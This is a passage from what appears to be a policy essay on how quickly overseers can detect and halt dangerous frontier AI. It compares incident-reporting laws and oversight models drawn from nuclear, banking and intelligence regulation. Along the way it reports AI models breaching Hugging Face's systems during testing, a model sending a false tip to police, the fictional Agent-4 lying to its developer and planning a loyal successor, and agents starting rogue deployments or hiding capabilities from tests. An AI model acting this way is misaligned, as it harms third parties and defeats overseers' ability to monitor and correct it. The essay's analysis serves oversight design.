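The board would also receive information more often as progress sped up. It would get reports every quarter, whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list, and whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor. Hastings-Woodhouse cites OpenAI's rule of testing at every doubling. Effective compute grows about tenfold in a normal year, so it doubles every 3.6 months at that pace, every 1.8 months at today's trend, and every 11 days if ten years of progress happen in one. The quarterly report would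 then be a backstop for slow periods.

The emergency halt applies only to training runs, but the greatest danger may come from a model that has finished training and is already doing research. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the board approve such use beforehand and require an emergency plan, but does not give every employee the right to halt it that they have for training runs. Extending the halt to models in use would be an improvement, but stopping them would be more disruptive than stopping a training run, since much of the project's other work might depend on them.

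The thresholds are a harder problem. A rule that halts work when a model becomes dangerous needs a test for danger. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that current tests are immature and that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models far beyond today's, and accepts that the project might therefore have to pause often and for long periods. False alarms would add to the delays, as would sabotage by insiders who claim to be worried about safety. The proposal requires approval from increasingly senior people for longer halts, which limits the harm one person can do.

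Political pressure could also undo the rule when it first mattered. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's own safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious competitor was overtaking it. An act of Congress would be harder to change than a company policy, but a president who believed a foreign rival was about to win might look for a way around it.

### A vote of six to four

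The committee in *AI 2027* faces almost all of these difficulties at once. By September 2027 in the story, the company OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a model named Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Together they make a year of progress on algorithms every week. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, but no proof. In October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times. The government then places several of its people alongside the company's leaders on a new Oversight Committee.

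The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Others answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. In one of the story's two endings, the committee votes six to four to slow down. It first cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate. Outside experts then help catch Agent-4 in contradictory lies, and the company shuts it down. In the other ending, which the scenario's writers drafted first because they found it more plausible, development races ahead and people lose control.

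How long an overseer has to act depends on the particular danger, and even very fast research may leave a few weeks. If the committee took two weeks to meet, hear both sides and vote, Agent-4 would make two years' worth of progress on algorithms in the meantime. The committee still succeeds in the first ending because Agent-4 plans to build a successor loyal to itself rather than escape, and the decisive change would come when that successor was ready.

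The scenario is fiction, so the vote is not evidence that a real committee would be brave or quick enough. The plot needed an event that could plausibly go either way. The group behind the scenario has since argued for avoiding such a situation altogether. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group now wants to slow AI research enough to delay superintelligence until 2040.

Hastings-Woodhouse's voting rule would have made the committee's task much easier. In the story, Agent-4 keeps working until a majority votes to stop it. If staff could instead halt a model in use, and restarting it took two-thirds of the committee, seven of the ten members would have to vote to continue. Agent-4 would then have stayed switched off even if the committee had voted six to four in favour of racing ahead. In the story, the safety researchers can only ask for a halt, so they would have needed the authority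 to impose one before the committee met.

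## Reports triggered by events, and the delay before anyone notices

If a developer must report certain events as they happen, its overseer does not have to wait for the next scheduled briefing. Unlike briefings on a fixed schedule, these reports come more often if faster AI progress makes the events more frequent. But a developer can report only what it has noticed, and in the summer of 2026 two leading developers were slow to notice what their own models had done.

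### Patrols and alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) is the source of political scientists' usual terms for this choice. In police-patrol oversight, legislators inspect a sample of an agency's activities, whether or not anyone has complained. In fire-alarm oversight, they set up rules that let outsiders monitor the agency and complain when it goes wrong, and they step in when someone does. The Senate committee's quarterly review of covert action is a patrol, and Newsweek's article about Nicaragua was an alarm.

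McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers alarms to patrols. Legislators on patrol spend much of their time examining activities that turn out to be fine, and still miss many that are not. An alarm requires little of them until somebody complains. A Congress that holds few hearings may therefore be less negligent than it looks.

The argument works only if somebody outside the agency can see what it is doing. The Federalist Society's *Oversight or Abdication* names whistleblowers, interest groups and constituents as the people who come forward. Secrecy keeps most of them from seeing a problem, and a model that only its developer uses has no customers to complain. That leaves the developer itself, its employees, and any outsiders the model harms to report problems.

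Employees know the most, but the new state laws do little to protect them. Late amendments to California's SB 53 narrowed the group of employees who qualify for protection, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). New York's final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, although earlier drafts included them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

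Both laws instead rely mainly on the company to report its own incidents. A company that has just lost control of a model has reason to downplay it, and the penalties are small. In New York, the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any developer large enough to face it.

### What three sets of rules require

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also contains reporting rules. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

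| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 to 15 days from awareness, depending on severity |
| Regular report on internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the state agrees to | None specifically on internal use |
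| Main triggers for other reports | Harm, or dangerous deception of the developer; release of a new model to outsiders | The same | Serious harm or a serious security breach; putting a new model on the market |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In use; the European Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |

New York's lawmakers settled their text in an amendment that the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

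- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, leads to death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or gets hurt as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion worth of property.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

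Only deception can trigger a report before anyone has been harmed. California's law works much the same way. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that losing control of a model is also reportable there only if it causes death or bodily injury.

A new model triggers a report only when the developer makes it available outside the company. Under the RAISE Act, developers must publish a transparency report when they "deploy" a model, which means making it available to a third party for use. A developer could move its entire research staff onto a far stronger model without triggering this report. Neither state law treats a new capability as a trigger by itself. The quarterly summary should eventually mention both the stronger internal model and the new capability, but the developer decides much of what goes into it. In California the developer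 can also set a different schedule, if it is reasonable, as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* points out.

Developers who sign the EU code must report within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that reasonable suspicion of the model's role is enough. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists follow-up updates every four weeks until the developer has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Before a model goes on the market, signatories must also tell the EU's AI Office how they have used it, including to develop other models, but this duty may never arise for a model that never goes on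 the market.

All three sets of rules require a report only after the developer has noticed something, but their deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days run from "discovering" an incident, according to the legal database Counsel Stack's copy of the text. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot gain time by putting off a formal conclusion. The EU's deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of the incident.

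Few people would read what the developers send. Both states exempt the reports from public records laws and limit who may see reports on internal use. The agencies may pass individual reports on, but they only have to send legislators a yearly report of anonymised totals, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. This is fairly close to intelligence oversight, and New York's reporting provisions likewise give the people who read the reports no power to halt a model.

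### Reporting a riskier model before it does harm

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues try to close the gap over new models with *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They find that all three sets of rules let developers decide most of what goes into a report on internal use, and that the state laws set no minimum standard for the safety plans behind it. They propose a common standard under which the timing of reports would depend on risk as well as the calendar.

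The guide applies to any internal system that is riskier than everything the developer has released. It may be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or have gone through a new kind of training that makes hidden goals harder to rule out. The developer asks whether its last argument for the system's safety still holds. That argument has to cover whether the model could do serious harm (means), whether it is inclined to (motive), and whether it would get the chance (opportunity). If any of these risks has grown, or if there is a serious and unexpected incident, the developer sends the regulator an updated argument within 14 days. Quarterly reports remain as a backstop, because many small changes can add up to a much riskier system even if none of them would justify a report alone.

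Anthropic's Mythos Preview shows how much sooner an event-triggered report could arrive than a quarterly one. Anthropic had an early version available internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. Under the IAPS proposal, a report would have been due by 10 March, four weeks before the announcement. A developer on a quarterly schedule that had sent its last summary on 23 February could have waited until 23 May to report the model.

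A developer can hardly fail to notice when it puts a new model to work, because its own staff decide to do it. The detection delay is close to zero, which makes this a much better trigger for a report than harm. A new capability is harder to use as a trigger because somebody has to discover it first, and a model may hide what it can do during tests.

Fourteen days is still slow if progress is very fast. Today's trend is about twice the normal pace, so a developer could make four weeks' worth of normal progress before the regulator heard anything. At ten times the normal pace, it could make nearly five months' worth. A first report could probably come sooner. Anthropic ran a 24-hour review before using Mythos Preview internally, so some of the evidence existed on the first day.

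The regulator also has to trust the reports it receives. Charnock and colleagues concede that without access to the models and their surrounding systems, outsiders can hardly check a report against anything except what the developer chooses to disclose. IAPS asks developers to include the best arguments against their own conclusions and to explain anything they leave out. That would help readers spot a weak report from an honest company, but it would help much less if the company were dishonest.

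### The dates of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models breached Hugging Face's systems during internal testing. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows how long a company can take to learn what its own models have done. The relevant activity began on 8 July, and the breach took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The next day, the company found evidence that its models were involved and told Hugging Face. It disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

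Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, so it had detected the breach within five days of its start. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. A reporting deadline, however, depends on when the developer notices, and that took eight days.

California did not require a report of the incident, which the state said fell below SB 53's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, thinks Newsom should have signed the broader one instead.

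Suppose, though, that SB 53 had covered the incident, that its clock had started with the alert on 19 July, and that OpenAI had used all the time allowed. The report would have reached the state on 3 August. If the overseers had then needed six weeks to act, as Congress did over Nicaragua, their measure would have taken effect on 14 September:

8 days to notice + 15 days to report + 42 days to react = 65 days

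A shorter deadline or a quicker overseer would reduce the total.

| Time allowed for the report | Total if overseers react in six weeks | Total if overseers react in one day |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days, as in California | 65 days | 24 days |
| 5 days, as in the EU for a serious cybersecurity breach | 55 days | 14 days |
| 72 hours, as in New York | 53 days | 12 days |
| None: the developer reports at once | 50 days | 9 days |

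The legal deadline hardly matters if the committee is slow, because deliberation takes most of the time. With a fast committee and New York's deadline, eight of the twelve days pass before the developer notices the breach. Even if the developer had reported as soon as it noticed and the committee had reacted in one day, the order would have come on 20 July, a week after the breach ended. In the timing condition for committees, the time the developer takes to notice and then report replaces the look interval, and a tighter legal deadline cannot by itself make the developer notice sooner.

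The deadlines are upper limits, and OpenAI made a public disclosure two days after its alert without being legally required to. It began stopping the tests soon after the alert but did not shut down the last copy of the model family until 29 July. A company with less to gain from openness might have waited until the deadline to report.

### Signs that came before the breach

The problem was more complicated than the eight days suggest, because OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual activity in the same kind of test. They investigated, and those on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July another alert led staff to take an internal system offline. They made changes and resumed testing on 7 July, the day before the activity that led to the breach. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

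A duty to report such signs might have brought overseers in before the breach. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, a report on the alert of 5 July would have been due on 8 July. An overseer that could act in a day would have had an order in place on 9 July, two days before the breach began. Under California's 15-day deadline, the same report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the breach ended. The overseer might have agreed with OpenAI's staff that the repairs were good enough. But a wider trigger would have given it the chance to disagree, which a shorter deadline for reporting harm could not have done.

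OpenAI has since asked for a wider trigger for reports. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI would limit such incidents to conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. This definition would cover the breach of Hugging Face even though nobody died. It would probably not cover the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, because what staff found on those dates was inside OpenAI's own systems.

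*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report published by the Carnegie Endowment, says that in November California still had to make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. It also treats the sorting of incident reports as a design problem. A very low reporting threshold could bury the few serious reports under hundreds of trivial ones, and a 72-hour deadline achieves little if the agency takes weeks to read the reports.

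### A false tip to the police

Outsiders affected by an AI's actions don't always realise there is anything to complain about. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). The tip ended up as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case that October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

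The tip did little damage, and it would not have been a critical safety incident under either state law. It matters here because of the two-month delay, which is slightly longer than California's 15 days and a six-week deliberation combined. The police had the evidence all along, but a false tip looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it, so only people at Anthropic could have recognized that a model wrote this one.

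### Better monitoring

Developers can reply that these delays came from poor monitoring, which they can improve. OpenAI has expanded its automatic review of its models' written reasoning and actions. It says its current system would have alerted its security team "more than a day before" the models breached Hugging Face. That would have been more than nine days earlier than the alert of 19 July.

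OpenAI now also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the system detects worrying activity, and the most severe alerts go to staff on call at any hour. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, staff let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it, whereas under the new rule they would have to rule out a problem before letting it continue.

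The improvement is probably real, but OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident in detail, and it is easier to catch a kind of behaviour after seeing it once. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the earlier monitoring as inadequate because it failed to alert the researchers running the tests. A model that behaves badly in a new way could get past the present system too.

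Faster detection would also help the developer much more than its overseers. If the alert had come on 10 July, OpenAI's staff could have paused the tests within about an hour and prevented the breach. A regulator with New York's deadline might have heard on 13 July and acted on 14 July, the day after the breach ended. Overseers could use the extra warning only if they received serious alerts at the same time as the developer's staff.

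Overseers could not usefully receive every alert. If a developer runs a million tasks a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 100,000, the monitor will produce ten false alarms a day. Overseers could ask to hear only about alerts that staff have failed to dismiss by the end of the 30-minute check. The duty to report would have to apply whether or not staff then paused the work. If only a pause led to a report, managers who wanted to avoid attention would have a reason to keep the model running.

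## Overseers with standing access in banks, nuclear plants and intelligence agencies

Overseers with standing access can look for problems on any day, without waiting for a briefing or for someone to report them. Nuclear inspectors, bank supervisors and several European intelligence overseers already have such access, so there is some evidence of how much time it saves.

### A resident, a live feed and a master key

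Standing access can take three forms. A regulator can station a person on site who walks around, reads documents and talks to staff. It can receive records, such as logs of what a model has done, as the company creates them. Or it can have the right to enter and search any system without asking first.

A person on site is like a colleague of the night watchman who works among the warehouse shelves all night, and a live feed is like a smoke detector connected to the watchman's desk. Either would probably alert him to smoke long before his next round. A right of entry is like a master key. It would let him into every aisle, but he would find the fire only if he went to look in the right one.

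| Form of access | What it shortens | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Person on site | Look interval, to about a day; detection delay, if the person notices something that staff have missed | One person can watch only one place at a time |
| Live feed of records | Look interval, to minutes, if a person or a program reads the feed | It contains only what the company records |
| Right to enter any system | The part of reaction time that overseers spend asking for evidence; look interval, but only as often as they use the right | Overseers have to know where to look |

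All three can also give overseers more warning by letting them see earlier signs, but none shortens the time overseers take to agree on a response.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

American nuclear inspectors used to travel to plants from five regional offices. According to *Is It Working*, they spent about a quarter of their time on site and the rest preparing inspections and evaluating the results. In June 1974 the government began a two-year trial in which two inspectors, based at or near the reactors, covered four sites. After a 1977 study of the trial, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved the use of resident inspectors and began by assigning them to 20 sites.

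Every plant now has at least two resident inspectors. In December 2022 there were about 150 in all, including some at fuel factories and construction sites, according to the NRC. Under NRC staffing policy, a site with three reactors normally gets three. The residents have an office at the plant, and federal rules require plants to give NRC staff "free and open access". The residents visit the control room, read the operators' logbook, watch tests and repairs, and check that the plant has fixed earlier problems. Employees can bring safety complaints to them directly.

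Even so, residents do not see everything. Two residents who each worked 40 hours a week and never overlapped would be present for 80 of the week's 168 hours. They do some inspections at weekends and outside normal hours, which makes the gaps harder to predict. Under the NRC inspection manual, many formal checks happen once a year, twice a year or every quarter, and others happen only when there is an event such as refuelling. A resident may walk past a piece of equipment every day but formally inspect it once a year.

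A resident inspector who finds a serious problem promptly tells the NRC's management and the plant's operators, who may fix it at once. The NRC then reviews how significant the problem is and decides whether to take enforcement action. The resident supplies much of the evidence for this decision but does not make it.

Leaving enforcement to people elsewhere gives some protection against capture, in which a regulator's staff come to see things as the regulated company does. As further safeguards, the NRC limits residents to seven years at one plant, requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with people who work there, and discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees. Residents also inspect other sites, which the NRC's *Resident Inspector* describes as a way to keep them objective.

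Rotation has drawbacks. The NRC (1997) thought that the limit, then five years, had helped resident inspectors stay objective, but it was already planning to try a seven-year limit to balance objectivity against experience. In deciding when to move an inspector, the NRC has also weighed a fresh look at the plant against continuity, and considered the hardship for the inspector's family. An AI developer's systems change much faster than a reactor does, so long experience of one site is probably worth less there, and a shorter limit would do less harm.

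### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings

Bank supervisors can have years of regular access and still act too late. The Federal Reserve assigns a dedicated team to each American banking group with assets of $100 billion or more. In what the Federal Reserve calls "continuous monitoring", the team meets with managers, reviews risk reports that the bank supplies, and talks with other supervisors. It does some of this weekly and the rest monthly, quarterly or as needed. The team also examines particular subjects in depth and rates the bank every year.

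Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It relied heavily on uninsured deposits, which customers had good reason to withdraw at the first sign of trouble. It was also badly exposed to rising interest rates, and had removed some of its protection against them while focusing on short-term profits.

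| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2020, 2021 and 2022 | Examiners notice weaknesses in how the bank manages interest-rate risk, but issue no formal finding |
| February 2021 | The bank passes the $100 billion threshold for closer supervision |
| 2 November 2021 | Supervisors issue six findings about its ability to raise cash |
| 31 May 2022 | Supervisors issue findings about its board, internal audit and risk management |
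| 15 November 2022 | Supervisors issue a formal finding on interest-rate risk |
| 8 March 2023 | The bank announces that it is selling securities and needs new capital |
| 9 March 2023 | Depositors start a run |
| 10 March 2023 | California's regulator closes the bank |

The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, from its review of the failure, puts withdrawals on 9 March at over $40 billion. Managers expected depositors to withdraw another $100 billion the next day.

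The Federal Reserve had issued the bank 54 findings since 2019, each telling it to correct a weakness, and 31 were still open when the bank closed. Twelve of those called for "immediate" attention, including one about repairing security flaws, which had been open for 33 months. The six findings about raising cash were 16 months old, and one of them criticised the bank's emergency funding plan.

Examiners took even longer to respond formally to the interest-rate weakness, noticing it in three successive yearly examinations before they issued a finding. They planned to lower the bank's rating but had not finished doing so 115 days after the finding. According to JD Supra's *FRB, FDIC and GAO Release Reports*, a formal agreement was still in preparation when the bank failed.

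The length of the list may have been part of the problem. Only one of the 31 findings was about interest rates, while 13 were about computer systems, data or security. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) compares this style of supervision to "management consulting" and argues that examiners should focus on the core risks to a bank's finances rather than simply become tougher. If that is right, more access could do harm by giving overseers more small problems to write down.

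### How continuous the supervision was

The Federal Reserve always had someone responsible for Silicon Valley Bank during these years, but its supervision had large gaps. Until 2021 it supervised the bank as part of a group of smaller banks that got less attention, so its reviews of the bank's liquidity were limited. In 2018 the Federal Reserve had raised the threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed the bank's move to closer supervision by at least three years. During the pandemic it paused examinations, and it cancelled some while the bank was growing rapidly.

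The move to closer supervision then caused its own delay. Nobody had planned for it, and the new team was due to take over only in July 2021, five months after the bank crossed the threshold. The team then needed considerable time to make its first assessments. It also inherited good ratings, which made the bank look well managed by default and made downgrades harder. Rotating nuclear inspectors carries a similar risk, because a newcomer has to learn the site and may trust a predecessor's judgement too readily.

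Supervisors got much of their information from the bank itself. When its internal measurements showed too much risk, the bank changed its assumptions so that the measured risk fell. With a live feed, supervisors would have received the misleadingly low figures sooner. To notice the new assumptions, they would have needed to compare them with the old ones or calculate the risk themselves.

The Federal Reserve also had 3% fewer supervisors in 2022 than in 2016, while the assets of American banks had grown by 37%, so each supervisor had on average about 41% more assets to watch. Its officials in Washington nevertheless rated the San Francisco office's supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022 and praised the team responsible for Silicon Valley Bank.

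### Two years to decide

Supervisors failed to act even on weaknesses they had found. The Federal Reserve itself said they were "too deliberative" because they kept collecting evidence and looked for consensus before acting. Staff said in interviews that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, although no formal policy required it. In 2021 they told the bank to expect a formal agreement about its computer systems, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* describes a letter that rated the bank's management satisfactory even though the concerns in it could have justified a lower rating.

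The Federal Reserve was judging itself with hindsight, and it had an interest in blaming the 2018 rule changes. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* points instead to inflation and to the Federal Reserve's own tightening of financial conditions. But the GAO (2023), Congress's audit office, also concluded that regulators did not escalate their actions in time. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found in its *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) that supervision had not kept up with the bank's changing risks. The evidence that supervisors acted too slowly is therefore stronger than the evidence about why they did.

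Supervisors had known about the interest-rate weakness for at least two years before the run, but they had only a day or two's warning of the run itself. Even a supervisor watching every withdrawal on 9 March could not have repaired the bank. Stronger requirements a year earlier would have made it more resilient, though the Federal Reserve concedes they might not have saved it.

An AI overseer's decision should take far less time to carry out than a bank supervisor's, because a developer can stop running a model within minutes, while a bank cannot rebuild its investments in a day. But AI overseers could easily spend as long collecting evidence and seeking consensus, particularly if a company disputes every sign of danger.

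### Logging in to an agency's databases

Intelligence overseers often have a strong legal right to information. *Surveillance by intelligence services*, a report by the European Union's rights agency, found that every member state gave at least one overseer full access to relevant data. In practice, many overseers ask the intelligence agency for information and rely on what it provides.

Vieth and Wetzling (2019), in *Data-driven Intelligence Oversight*, use a stricter test, under which overseers have direct access only if they can log in to an agency's working systems and retrieve and analyse data of their own choosing. Six European bodies met this test in 2019, in Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Even these bodies may not see everything, because agencies limit which data their own employees can open and are likely to apply some of the same limits to overseers.

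British, Danish and Norwegian intelligence overseers use terminals at the agencies' premises, while Swiss overseers can log in from their own office. Some overseers have permanent access and others get it only for a particular investigation. In Britain, inspectors at MI5, the domestic security service, can search its analysts' requests to use bulk communications data, for instance to find every request that contains the word "journalist".

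Direct access lets overseers make random and unannounced checks. Vieth and Wetzling expect such checks to encourage officials to follow the rules, since officials cannot know which matters overseers will examine. This expectation is plausible, but it rests on interviews and published reports rather than measurements of officials' behavior.

Standing access saves time only when overseers use it. Vieth and Wetzling therefore propose software that would read an agency's logs and alert overseers to unusual searches or to data going to foreign services. Overseers could then follow the agency's activity in something closer to real time, rather than only having the right to go in and inspect it. Small budgets also limit oversight. Vieth and Wetzling suspected that most European countries spent less than 1% as much on oversight as on intelligence. In Germany, 1% of the 2018 federal intelligence budget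 would have been about €14 million, while the secretariat that served two of the country's main oversight bodies had €3 million.

### Supervising Dutch cyber operations while they run

The Netherlands has tried to use standing access to make intelligence work faster. It has two specialised overseers. The TIB rules in advance on whether the civilian and military intelligence services may use intrusive powers such as hacking and tapping. The CTIVD supervises how they use those powers. According to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), the CTIVD has direct access to all relevant information and systems. It may enter any premises except a home whose occupant refuses, and the services' employees have to answer its questions.

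A temporary law that took effect on 1 July 2024 moved some of the TIB's work to the CTIVD. It covers investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes, which the Dutch government says include China, Russia and Iran. The head of a service can now approve exploring a computer system before a hack without asking the TIB. The services can also add a target's new identifiers, such as another phone number, to a running operation without a new request. In return, the CTIVD can order them to stop using a power, destroy the data they collected, or both. A minister who disagrees can appeal to the country's highest administrative court.

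The Dutch intelligence services had complained that the older law slowed them down. An approval describes an operation as the services expect it to go, but a cyber operation may soon change. The Dutch government's *Brief van de ministers van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties en van Defensie* (2025) explains the change in the law as an attempt to match supervision to the stage and pace of the work.

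The change also alters the effect of a slow decision. An operation has to wait while the TIB considers a request, but one that is already running continues, along with any harm it does, while the CTIVD considers it. Binding supervision during the work is therefore safe only if the overseer notices problems and decides quickly.

Under the temporary law, the services must tell the CTIVD and wait five days before giving a foreign partner data from exploratory bulk interception. But the CTIVD can only advise the minister against sharing the data. In its letter to parliament, the CTIVD (2025) calls this illogical and asks for its judgement to be binding here too.

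### A law its overseer was not ready for

When the law took effect, the CTIVD had too little office space and too few staff to fully supervise its use. The government had promised ten extra posts in 2022, but the CTIVD did not move into additional office space until April 2025. That October, 15 months after the law took effect, it took on full binding supervision of everything except one kind of data analysis whose legal basis was still in dispute. The TIB would approve requests only if the CTIVD could supervise what followed, so the services could not make full use of the faster procedure until the CTIVD was ready.

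As a result, the official evaluation provides little evidence of whether the law works. According to the TIB, the services applied the law to only 1.5% of their requests in 2025. In December 2025, ministers reported that the services had become faster and more agile where they could use it, but they based this on interviews inside the services. The TIB (2025) saw no significant extra results from hacking operations under the law and thought it too early for a full judgement. In the Dutch government's *Beantwoording inzake Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (2026), ministers agreed that the services had hardly been able to use important parts of the law. It expires on 1 July 2028.

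The new procedure even slowed some decisions. In a few cases the TIB took more than four weeks to rule on a request. It said that the law raised new legal questions and that the possibility of an appeal forced it to write longer, more complete judgements. Ministers are now considering a legal deadline for these rulings, but the TIB has reservations about it. An AI developer would probably want a right of appeal against an order to stop a model. That right could add weeks to the reaction time unless the order took effect during the appeal. Overseers might also deliberate longer before issuing an order.

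By December 2025 the CTIVD had not used its binding power. It said milder interventions had worked, partly because the services knew it could go further. This is weak evidence, since the CTIVD had supervised the whole law for only two months, but it fits the idea that an overseer with real authority can often get a quick result by asking.

The CTIVD's "continuous" supervision also includes scheduled checks. It meets the services' chief information officers every quarter to discuss their data systems. At least twice a year it checks a sample of their decisions about whether to report unknown software flaws, and once a year it examines their work with certain state bodies on digital security. It receives notifications between these dates and can log in whenever it wants, but its staff do not necessarily have time to look every day.

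Overseers who search a service's systems also cannot find what nobody has written down. In 2025 the CTIVD reported that the civilian service had unlawfully passed on personal data by word of mouth and had recorded this only four years later, so an earlier search of its systems would have found no record. A person on site might have heard about the conversation, which is a good reason to combine the different forms of access.

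### Who can order a stop

Overseers with similar access can have very different powers, even in neighbouring countries. According to the *Brief overview of intelligence and security oversight bodies in certain countries*, compiled by Norway's parliamentary EOS Committee, Denmark's board can see every relevant system but, in its regular supervision, can only recommend changes. If the service refuses, the minister decides. Finland's Intelligence Ombudsman can order an agency to stop using a method the ombudsman considers unlawful.

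| Overseer | Access | What follows an objection |
|---|---|---|
| NRC resident inspectors | At the plant every day | The agency decides whether to enforce |
| Federal Reserve team at a large bank | Regular meetings, examinations and reports from the bank | The team issues findings; the local Reserve Bank and staff in Washington agree on ratings |
| CTIVD under the temporary law | Direct access to all relevant systems | It can order a stop; the minister can appeal |
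| CTIVD's own investigations under the ordinary law | Direct access to all relevant systems | It reports to ministers and parliament |
| Danish Intelligence Oversight Board | Direct access to all relevant systems | It recommends; the minister decides if the service refuses |
| Finnish Intelligence Ombudsman | Extensive rights of access and inspection | The ombudsman can order a stop |

A dispute under the ordinary Dutch law shows how long an objection can last when the overseer cannot give orders. The CTIVD concluded that the services had no adequate legal basis for some of their joint cybersecurity work with companies. It told the heads of the services in December 2023, ministers in April 2024 and parliament in February 2025. Ministers maintained that the existing law was sufficient. They may have been right, but the CTIVD could not settle the dispute through its access to the services'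 systems. The services promised new rules for the first quarter of 2026, more than two years after the first objection.

Standing access can therefore cut the look interval to almost zero without shortening the time it takes to decide. Suppose an AI overseer needs four weeks to reach a decision, about as long as the TIB's slowest rulings, and the developer then stops the model at once. With quarterly reports, the overseer might need 17 weeks from the first sign. With daily access, it would need four weeks and a day, which would just fit into a five-week warning window. If it took two years to decide, as the bank supervisors did, daily access would make almost no difference.

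Overseers could decide faster by letting a resident halt a model in use without waiting for a committee to meet, much as Hastings-Woodhouse would let staff halt a training run. This would make capture more dangerous, because a company could prevent a halt by winning over one person. Two residents who could each order a halt alone would be harder to influence, but would probably cause more false alarms.

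## Evaluators placed inside AI developers

In the autumn of 2026, assessors from private research organisations began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI at the companies' invitation. Until then, outsiders had relied mostly on periodic assessments to learn how developers used their own unreleased models, and these described a company as it had been weeks or months earlier.

### How old the assessments were

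The broadest of these assessments, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and shared unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running by themselves without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but lacked the means to make it very hard to stop. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

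The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and the public report came out on 19 May, when its evidence was 64 to 92 days old. Some of the delay came from getting the companies' agreement. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which of their unpublished information METR could use, and they received a draft of the public report a week before publication.

METR tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026. If that one ends in mid-December and publication again takes 64 days, the second report will appear in mid-February 2027. Readers will have only the first report until then, so just before the second one appears their information will be:

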